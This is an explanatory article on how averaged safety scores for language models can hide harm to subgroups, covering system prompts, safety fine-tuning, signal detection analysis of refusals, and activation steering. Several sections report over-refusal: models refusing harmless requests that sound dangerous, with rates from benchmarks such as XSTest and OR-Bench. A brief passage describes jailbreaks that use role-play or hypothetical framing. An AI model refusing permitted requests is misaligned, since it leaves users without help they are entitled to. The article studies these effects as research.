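# Hidden subgroup harms in AI safety interventions evaluated by average effect

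## What can an average effect hide?

A hidden subgroup harm occurs when a change improves results on average but worsens them for an identifiable part of the population. Medical researchers have long known that a drug that lowers deaths across a whole trial may raise them among patients with a particular condition. The same problem arises in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually judge each safety change by the model's average score over many test requests. That score can rise while the model gets worse at one kind of request, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous, or requests in one language.

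### Safety interventions and their scores

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to a model to make it safer. One common method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Another method is to change the system prompt, a text that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The operator can rewrite it at any time without changing the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that updates to its system prompt had largely dealt with a decline in how two new models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. In activation steering, the developer adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations, the intermediate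 numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes. This might, for instance, make the model more likely to refuse.

Developers typically score an intervention by running a fixed set of test prompts and counting the acceptable responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, compares the model's responses with and without a system prompt. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with a near-final version of the prompt for the claude.ai website. Anthropic also tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects across the same areas and languages. The rate of over-refusal (refusing a harmless request) rose from 0% without the prompt to 0.34% with it.

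Each of those rates pools 112 combinations of policy area and language. If the combinations were equal in size and all the new refusals fell into one of them, the model would have started refusing 38% of the harmless requests there. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an overall rate of 0.34% does not exclude it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar primary metric, the share of responses that the company's safety policies allow. OpenAI reports it by category and also plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. The plot shows any trade-off between the two, but each axis is still an average.

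### The average as a weighted sum

Statisticians describe the effect of an intervention with potential outcomes. For an input $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome with the intervention and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it. If a grader marks each response as safe or unsafe, the outcome is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The effect on that one input is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and the average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of this difference over all inputs:

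$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$$

A stratum, or subgroup, is a set of inputs, users or patients that share traits known before the intervention, such as the language of a prompt or the age of a patient. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same mean difference among those whose traits $X_i$ equal some value $x$:

$$\text{CATE}(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid X_i = x]$$

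These are the definitions that Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, give for patients. If strata $1, \dots, K$ divide the test set without overlap, and stratum $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of it, the two quantities are tied together by simple arithmetic:

$$\text{ATE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \, \text{CATE}_k$$

Consider an invented test set of 1,000 prompts, 900 of them in English and 100 in a second language.

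| Stratum | Prompts | Safe without the intervention | Safe with the intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) | +10 points |
| Second language | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) | −30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 870 (87%) | +6 points |

The weighted sum gives the same answer, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. A developer who looks only at the bottom row sees a six-point improvement and misses that the number of unsafe responses in the second language has quadrupled, from 10 to 40.

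The average effect depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. If the second language makes up a share $p$ of the test set, the average effect in points is $10 - 40p$. It falls to zero when $p$ reaches 25%, and at 50% the same intervention on the same model shows a ten-point loss. The shares in a test set may also differ from those in actual use. OpenAI built its main benchmarks from conversations that its existing models had not yet handled ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety can change with the benchmark and with the evaluator that grades the responses.

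A subgroup that is missing from the test set has a weight of zero, so no amount of harm to it can change the score. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) shows how much such a score can leave out. The study used jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role-play or a hypothetical framing to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on the jailbreaks that had most often succeeded against it, each paired with a safe response from the model itself. The share of new jailbreaks that drew a harmful response fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But refusals rose from 22.4% to 83.8% on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32.0% on plain harmless prompts.

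Fine-tuning itself explains little of that rise. A control model trained on plain harmless prompts refused 32.4% of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. An evaluation that counted only successful attacks would show a gain of 9.4 points and leave out a 61.4-point drop in correct handling of the harmless lookalikes. Even a score that pooled the two sets would rise if the lookalikes made up less than about 13% of the prompts. When the researchers mixed an equal number of harmless lookalikes into the training data, refusals of such prompts fell to 49.0%, still more than twice the original rate, and successful attacks rose to 5.1%.

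Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that limiting the average damage from fine-tuning can still leave unacceptable damage on some prompts. They measure the damage on each prompt by the drop in the log-probability of the desired safe reply. Suppose a developer allows a mean drop of at most $m$ and considers a drop of more than $t$ on any one prompt unacceptable, where $t$ is larger than $m$. Then for any fraction $a$ with $a \times t < m$, the mean can stay within its limit while a fraction $a$ of the prompts worsen unacceptably. In the proof's example, a fraction $a$ worsen by slightly more than $t$ and the rest do not change. With a limit of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, almost 10% of prompts could cross the threshold.

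No prompt improves in that construction. When some prompts do improve, as the English ones did in the table, their gains can offset even larger losses. Entesari and Fazlyab propose capping the share of prompts that worsen beyond the threshold, and they set the cap at 5% in their main experiments. The cap limits how many prompts worsen that much but not which ones, so all of the permitted 5% could be in one language.

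### Disparity, unequal benefit and harm

Scores broken down by stratum can also be misread. In the table, the model ends with 90% safe responses in English and 60% in the second language. This 30-point gap is a level disparity, meaning a difference in the outcome between strata, and it does not by itself show that the intervention harmed anyone. If the model had started at 80% and 50%, both languages would have gained ten points and the final scores would have been the same. An evaluation that tests only the finished model cannot distinguish that case from the one in the table.

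A stratum is harmed when its average outcome is worse with the intervention than without it, as when the second language drops from 90% to 60%. A group can also benefit less than others without being harmed. If English rose from 80% to 90% and the second language from 58% to 60%, the gap would widen by eight points. Speakers of the second language might reasonably object that the developer's work had mostly served other people, but their own results would have improved. A disparity can shrink even though one group is harmed. If English rose from 60% to 80% while the second language fell from 90% to 85%, the gap would narrow from 30 points to 5, and an audit of disparities would show an improvement.

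An intervention can also make outcomes worse for some inputs in a stratum that improves on average. The English prompts went from 720 safe responses to 810. This could mean that 90 prompts changed from unsafe to safe and none changed the other way, or that all 180 unsafe responses became safe and 90 safe ones became unsafe. The CATE is ten points in both cases, but the fraction harmed, the share of inputs whose own outcome gets worse, is zero in the first and 10% in the second. Researchers can't observe this fraction directly in a drug trial, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not, but a developer can at least run the same prompt with and without the intervention.

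How serious this harm is depends partly on whether it is really scattered. If all 90 newly unsafe prompts concerned medication, medical questions in English would be a harmed subgroup that the division by language had concealed. A CATE is itself an average, so it can hide harm within a broad subgroup, just as the overall score can.

### Differences in size and differences in direction

When a treatment's effect varies with a trait, statisticians say the treatment and the trait interact. Educational psychologists, who study which pupils gain from which teaching, call this an aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI). An interaction is quantitative if the effect varies in size but not direction, and qualitative if the treatment helps one stratum and harms another. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) uses "qualitative" in this sense. *Assessing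 subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) also uses it for a treatment that helps one subgroup and has no effect on another. The narrower sense suits the study of harm better, because an intervention that has no effect on a stratum does not harm it.

The scale of measurement affects the size of an effect but not its direction. White and Elbourne illustrate this with a British trial of ultrasound examination for infants with suspected hip dysplasia, a malformation of the hip joint. The investigators hoped that ultrasound would spare some infants treatment. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected the condition, 96.6% received treatment without ultrasound and 68.4% with it. Where suspicion was moderate, the shares were 32.3% and 27.9%. The reduction was about 28 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But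 the ratios of the treatment rate with ultrasound to the rate without it were 0.71 and 0.86, which are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

Changing the scale cannot make a harmed stratum appear unharmed. If an intervention raises the rate of unsafe responses in that stratum, the difference is above zero and the ratio is above one. White and Elbourne note that changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction but cannot remove a qualitative one.

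Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, so an average near zero doesn't prove that an intervention does nothing. Sverdrup and colleagues describe research on how hospital admission affects later suicidal behaviour in suicidal patients who come to an emergency department. Several observational studies and two small experiments found no average effect, but a later observational study found that admission helped one group of patients and harmed another. That finding depends on the assumption that the researchers had accounted for the factors that guided the decision to admit. A randomised trial would not need this assumption.

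An estimated loss in one subgroup may be noise. Tanniou and colleagues report a calculation by Li and co-workers, who assumed that a treatment helps every subgroup equally and that the trial as a whole shows a statistically significant benefit. Under these assumptions, at least one of six subgroups will appear to do worse on the treatment about 12% of the time, and at least one of 15 will about 27% of the time. Chance is much less likely to produce a statistically significant subgroup loss. With 15 subgroups, the probability is below 1%.

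### Why this is not Simpson's paradox

The table of 1,000 prompts may remind readers of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison goes one way in every subgroup and the opposite way in the pooled data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces it to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903; the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) gives an example from real medical data. Treatment 1 succeeded in 81 of 87 patients (93%) in one group and 192 of 263 (73%) in another. Treatment 2 did worse in both groups, succeeding in 234 of 270 (87%) and 55 of 80 (69%). Yet it did better in the pooled data, with 289 successes among 350 patients (83%) against 273 among 350 (78%) for Treatment 1.

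The reversal occurs because the two treatments were given to different mixes of patients. Three quarters of the patients on Treatment 1 were in the group where both treatments succeed less often, compared with under a quarter of those on Treatment 2. If each treatment had been given to the combined mix of 357 patients from one group and 343 from the other, and its success rate in each group had stayed the same, Treatment 1 would have succeeded in 83% of patients and Treatment 2 in 78%.

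When an evaluation sends the same prompts to a model with and without an intervention, each stratum has the same share $p_k$ in both sets of scores. The average effect is then the sum of the stratum effects weighted by those shares, so the average score cannot rise if every stratum's score falls. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) states the general theorem that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. If the average rises from 81% to 87% on a fixed test set, at least one stratum must have gained, but others may have fallen.

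The guarantee no longer holds when the mix changes. The mix can differ when a developer compares a new score with an old one from a different test set. OpenAI cautions that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones because policies, graders and datasets change. The mix can also change in live use, if people whose requests the model now refuses stop sending them.

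A subtler failure occurs when the intervention moves cases between subgroups. Pearl's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) discusses this as the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the one they entered. For example, an evaluator might sort five responses by tone, where the cautious ones have quality scores of 1 and 2 and the direct ones have scores of 3, 4 and 5. A new system prompt adds a disclaimer to the response that scored 3, which leaves its quality unchanged but makes it count as cautious. The cautious average rises from 1.5 to 2 and the direct average from 4 to 4.5, although no response has improved and the overall average is still 3. Sorting by the language or topic of the prompt avoids this error, because a system prompt cannot change what the user typed.

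## Do safety prompts sharpen a model's judgement or only make it refuse more?

Developers add a safety prompt to make a model refuse more harmful requests. Refusals may rise because the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious. A test on harmful requests alone shows the same improvement in both cases, but in the second, the model also refuses more people whose requests are harmless.

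### Discriminability and criterion

Psychologists separate these two explanations with signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* traces to research on the limits of the senses. In a typical experiment, an observer decides whether a faint signal was present. A yes is a hit if there was a signal and a false alarm if there wasn't. For a language model, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm.

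The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution for each kind of request. The two distributions have the same spread, but the one for harmful requests has a higher mean. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the means in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a lower criterion means that the model refuses more readily. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, then:

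$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two formulas for a memory test, in which people say whether they have seen an item before. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$, researchers can work back from the two refusal rates:

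$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Lowering $c$ raises both $H$ and $F$, because $c$ has a minus sign in both of the first two formulas. Lowering the criterion alone therefore improves how the model handles harmful requests and worsens how it handles harmless ones, which is a qualitative interaction. A developer who wants the model to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones needs a higher $d'$.

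### Why the average depends on the mix of requests

Suppose a model has a $d'$ of 2 and refuses 80% of harmful requests. Its criterion is then 0.16, and it refuses about 12% of harmless requests. A new safety prompt lowers the criterion to −0.28 and leaves $d'$ unchanged.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80.0% | 90.0% | +10.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 12.3% | 23.6% | +11.3 |
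| Correct decisions, test set 90% harmful | 80.8% | 88.6% | +7.9 |
| Correct decisions, traffic 99% harmless | 87.6% | 76.5% | −11.1 |

The new prompt looks like a clear success on the test set and a clear failure in use, although the model behaves identically in both, because the prompt raises the average only if harmful requests make up more than about 53% of the total. To refuse 90% of harmful requests without refusing any more harmless ones, the model would need a $d'$ of 2.44.

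A developer might still prefer the new prompt, because answering a harmful request can do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. Among 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, the new prompt prevents 10 harmful answers but causes about 1,118 more wrong refusals. It is worthwhile if one harmful answer is at least as bad as about 112 wrong refusals, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon but much less so for a rude joke. Signal detection theory allows for such choices. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer can adjust the criterion to the payoffs of hits and false alarms.

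Average accuracy leaves those payoffs out. If a share $q$ of requests is harmful, accuracy is highest at the threshold where a request is equally likely to be harmful or harmless:

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{1-q}{q}$$

For the model in the table, this gives a criterion of −1.1 on the test set and 2.3 on the live traffic. At 2.3, the model would refuse only about 10% of harmful requests. Reweighting the test set to match real traffic is therefore not enough to produce a sensible safety score. A developer needs both refusal rates and a judgement about how bad each error is.

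### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions of ten types, including how to kill a Python process or build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions with similar wording for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after this and other criticism.

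A 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral had the opposite problem. Without a system prompt, it fully refused 0.8% of the safe questions but complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested. A safety prompt made it comply with fewer unsafe questions but raised full refusals of safe ones to 9.6%. The new refusals were concentrated in a few types of question. The model refused 28% of questions about violence in safe settings, such as games and films, up from none, but still refused none about definitions or historical events. Each type has only 25 questions, so 28% is seven refusals. Even so, the pattern suggests that analysing all harmless requests as one group would miss some of the people a prompt harms.

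Later benchmarks are larger because language models generate most of the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists OR-Bench, which has 1,319 prompts that a model built from toxic words, and PHTest, which has 3,269. Other models then checked that the prompts were harmless, so some labels may be wrong.

All of these prompts are difficult by design, so the refusal rate on them overstates how often most users are refused. Ordinary harmless requests are easier to distinguish from harmful ones, so $d'$ is higher. If $d'$ were 4 in the earlier example, raising refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 90% would raise refusals of harmless ones from 0.08% to 0.33%. Accuracy on traffic that is 99% harmless would still fall, but only by 0.15 percentage points. Most of the harm from a lower criterion falls on people whose legitimate work or curiosity takes them close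 to dangerous subjects.

### What safety prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, directly tested whether prompts change $d'$ or $c$. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might tell the model to put safety first, an explicit one stated when to refuse, and the clearest also stated what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten openly available models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and three proprietary models received a much smaller set.

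Prompt family had a large effect on the criterion and a small one on discriminability. In all 13 models, the criterion was lower under the prompts that favoured refusing, with a mean of 0.302, than under those that favoured answering, with a mean of 0.553. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Gupta and Tanwisuth report a partial eta squared (the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) for prompt family of 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for discriminability.

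Clearer instructions also made the models more inclined to refuse. The mean criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the clearest. Mean $d'$ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting a vague safety prompt in more detail may thus mainly increase refusals rather than improve judgement.

There is much less evidence for the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. Only eight of the 28 requests that Gupta and Tanwisuth used to compare all 13 models were unsafe, so a different answer to one of those eight would change a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests under a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The estimates of $d'$ for these three models (2.88 to 4.08) are therefore rough. The main result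 does not depend on them. Among the ten models with full data, prompt family had a larger effect on the criterion (partial eta squared 0.360) than on discriminability (0.063).

The scoring has limits too. A small language model classified the responses, and it agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses from the proprietary models. Most of the disagreements concerned safe alternatives. For dangerous requests, the analysis also counts any response other than a refusal as a miss, even if the model asks a clarifying question or offers a safe alternative.

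The simple formula for $d'$ also assumes that the evidence varies equally whether or not a signal is present. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a version of the theory in which it varies more when a signal is present. If harmful requests vary more than harmless ones in how dangerous they look, lowering the threshold will reduce the $d'$ calculated from the simple formula, even though the underlying distributions have not changed. This could explain why the answering prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, which had the highest criterion, also had a slightly higher $d'$ than some of the others.

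A change unrelated to a request's content can also move the refusal threshold. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found that attaching a blank image made refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise or fall together in all 14 model settings where both changed clearly.

### When a prompt does improve discrimination

Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistical tests compare safety prompts with one another and exclude the condition without a prompt, so they don't measure the effect of adding a prompt where there was none, which may be different. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studied that effect in eight open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with matching verbs. For example, one harmful question was how to capture a person against their will, and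 its harmless match was how to capture precious moments with a camera.

The researchers examined the activations that each question produced. Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, towards the region where the models tend to refuse. Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful questions even without a prompt, so its official safety prompt could not reduce harmful compliance, but it raised the share of harmless questions refused from 4% to 21%.

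The results were much better for some models with less safety training. One version of OpenChat complied with 58% of the harmful questions without a prompt and 3% with Llama 2's prompt, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0% to 1%. If these figures are treated as simple refusal rates, with the usual correction for zeros, $d'$ rises from about 2.4 to 4.0. This estimate is imprecise because the refusal rates for harmless questions are so close to zero. The increase is compatible with what the researchers saw inside the models. A model can distinguish harmful questions internally and still answer them, so a prompt that gets it to act on that distinction will improve $d'$ as measured from refusals.

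Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, obtained similar results with newer models. They added a prompt asking the model to consider whether the combined information in a long text could cause harm. They measured how often three OpenAI models avoided fulfilling harmful requests and how often they refused sensitive but harmless ones. The last column below gives $d'$, calculated from the published rates.

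| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% | 2.8 → 3.4 |

Safety improved in all three models, but the effect on harmless requests varied. GPT-5.2 refused almost six times as many of them, while GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer. The decrease for GPT-4.1 was about five responses out of 300, so it may be due to chance. But even if harmless refusals did not change, the 56-point rise in safe responses would be hard to reconcile with a pure shift of criterion.

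The scoring probably exaggerates the gains in $d'$. An automated judge rated each response from 1 (a complete refusal) to 5 (fulfilling the request). Fu and colleagues counted a response to a harmful request as safe unless it scored 5, but counted a harmless request as refused only if the response scored 1. A prompt that made every answer vaguer could therefore raise the safety figure without raising the refusal figure. GPT-5.2's users with harmless requests were worse off whether or not its $d'$ improved, since a large enough fall in the criterion can outweigh better discrimination.

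### Over-refusal after safety fine-tuning

Differences between models are much larger than differences between prompts. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, estimates of $d'$ ranged from 0.98 to 4.08 across models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and reached a similar conclusion. The rate at which models refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate at which they complied with harmful ones (−0.032). If the models differed only in their criterion, that correlation would be negative. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, a model from India, did worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

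Training can evidently teach a model to tell harmful requests from safe ones, but safety fine-tuning often lowers its threshold for refusing instead. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Safe responses to openly stated harmful requests rose from 72% to 100% in both versions, but refusals of XSTest's safe questions also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% in one and 36.4% in the other.

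Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for why the two kinds of refusal rise together. Training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse other prompts, in proportion to how similar they are to the first. Two prompts are similar in this sense if the same changes to the model's weights affect its responses to both. Lu and colleagues found that toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic were highly similar throughout ordinary fine-tuning, so training the model to refuse the first kind also made it refuse more of the second.

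The form of the training examples may contribute to over-refusal. Many safety datasets pair harmful prompts with a stock refusal followed by an explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that models learn to associate the stock refusal with both the prompt's harmful meaning and its superficial features, such as the word "kill".

### Training that improves discrimination

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) divides existing remedies for over-refusal into methods that reshape the boundary during training and targeted interventions such as activation steering. Lu and colleagues take the training approach. Before the usual safety fine-tuning, they train the model to give different internal activations to toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic. They then fine-tune it on the same data as a comparison model that skipped this first stage.

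On OR-Bench, the extra stage cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 41% to 15%. On separate tests with toxic prompts, its safe responses fell from 93% to 91%. These figures imply a rise in $d'$ from about 1.7 to 2.4. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved on both measures, with refusals of harmless prompts falling from 28% to 17% and safe responses rising from 72% to 81%. The extra stage also weakened Llama-3-8B's general knowledge, as its accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

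Simply adding toxic-sounding prompts with helpful answers to the fine-tuning data worked less reliably. It reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 66% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B but left them at 41% for Llama-3-8B. The choice of harmless examples seems to matter. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes extracting the harmless parts of harmful training prompts and building new harmless examples around them. In a Llama 2 model, fine-tuning with general-purpose harmless data sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Examples built this way kept those refusals much lower and still made the model safer.

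A developer can also train a model to give a safe partial answer when a full one would be dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each response is scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low. When a request could serve both legitimate and harmful ends, the model can get a high reward by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous details.

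The OpenAI researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe completions gave safer responses to dual-use requests than the one trained to refuse, and it was about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. Refusal rates alone would misrepresent this improvement, because they would count a safe partial answer to a dangerous request as a failure to refuse.

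## Which inputs does activation steering push the wrong way?

Activation steering adds the same vector to a model's activations for every input, but it can push the model towards the intended behaviour on some inputs and away from it on others. Lowering a model's refusal threshold has a more uniform effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces new activations. To build a steering vector, a developer compares the activations that contrasting examples produce at one layer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common method called contrastive activation addition. Each example has a question $x$ and two possible answers, $y^+$, which shows the behaviour, and $y^-$, which does not. If the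 behaviour is honesty, the question might be whether Paris is in France, with "yes" as $y^+$ and "no" as $y^-$. The developer runs the model on the question with each answer attached and records the activations $a(x, y)$ at the answer. The steering vector is the mean difference over $n$ examples:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

When the model answers a new question, the developer replaces its activations $h$ at that layer with $h + \lambda v$. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour.

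The vector is an average, so it can misrepresent some of the examples used to compute it. Suppose the two answers differ by 2 units in one direction in two examples, and by 1 unit in the opposite direction in a third. The mean difference is 1 unit in the majority's direction, so adding it may push inputs like the third example away from the behaviour.

Even a vector that represents most examples well need not affect every input in the same way. Let $m(x)$ be the strength of the model's preference for $y^+$ over $y^-$. For a small $\lambda$, the change in that preference is approximately

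$$\Delta m(x) \approx \lambda \, \nabla m(x) \cdot v$$

where $\nabla m(x)$ is the direction of change in the activations that would raise the preference fastest. This direction varies from input to input, because the later layers do not respond to the activations in a simple linear way. If it lies more than 90 degrees from $v$, steering weakens the preference that it was meant to strengthen.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

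Tan and colleagues were the first to study this variation input by input. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a personality trait or an attitude, and two models now several generations old, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They measured $m(x)$ as the difference between the logits of the two answers, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. For each question, they repeated the measurement at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect, and they call such inputs anti-steerable.

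Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on them. In some, the inputs fell into two clusters, one of which was anti-steerable. Earlier studies missed this because they mostly reported the average effect.

The researchers ran each input with and without steering, so they could see the effect on each one directly. But a negative slope does not always change the model's answer. If steering lowers the preference for the desired answer from 4 to 3.5, the model still prefers it. So the share of anti-steerable inputs is probably higher than the share of answers that steering makes worse.

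Some of the variation came from the question format. The researchers had randomised which answer was labelled A and which B, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. The models were still easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular letter, which was B in one dataset about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness.

Such a bias could harm half the inputs. Suppose steering raises the preference for the desired answer by 2.5 when that answer is A and lowers it by 0.5 when it is B. If each letter is the desired answer half the time, the average effect is +1, but steering pushes the preference the wrong way on every question where the desired answer is B. Breaking the results down by topic would not reveal the harmed subgroup, because each topic would contain both kinds of question.

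In some of the real datasets, answer format explained much of the variation in steerability. In others, most of it remained unexplained.

The average steerability of a dataset was similar in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), so it seems to depend more on the behaviour and the examples than on the model. Steering tended to work less well when Tan and colleagues added instructions that were not in the vector's training examples. The drop was larger when the instructions changed the model's ordinary behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. Developers usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do, which is when a vector may be least dependable.

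### What predicts reliable steering

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in Llama 2 on 36 similar datasets, using seven ways of writing the training prompts. The average effect was positive with all seven, but steering pushed about a third of all inputs the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

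Two properties of the training examples predicted how reliable a steering vector would be. The first was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector and each example's difference in activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when opposed. The second was how well the activations for $y^+$ and $y^-$ separate along the steering direction, which Braun and colleagues measured with $d'$, the discriminability index from signal detection theory. Datasets with higher agreement and a higher $d'$ had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

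The problem does not appear to come from too little training data. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), compared vectors built from small samples with vectors built from 500 examples. For most datasets, 150 examples were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-example vector, and the main experiments used 250. More examples would give a more precise estimate of the same mean, which would still misrepresent some inputs. Braun concludes that a single fixed direction is too simple to capture some behaviours, and researchers have since tried to overcome this limitation with steering that adapts to the input.

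Newer models show a similar relationship. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models on 38 datasets. It measured how well the two sets of examples are separated by dividing the squared length of each steering vector by the total variance of the activations within the sets. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The paper did not test whether better separation causes better steering.

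Some steering vectors distinguish texts with and without a behaviour very well, yet adding them consistently weakens the behaviour instead of strengthening it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) found such vectors when steering attention heads, the model components that carry information between parts of a text. Detecting these vectors and reversing their sign improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

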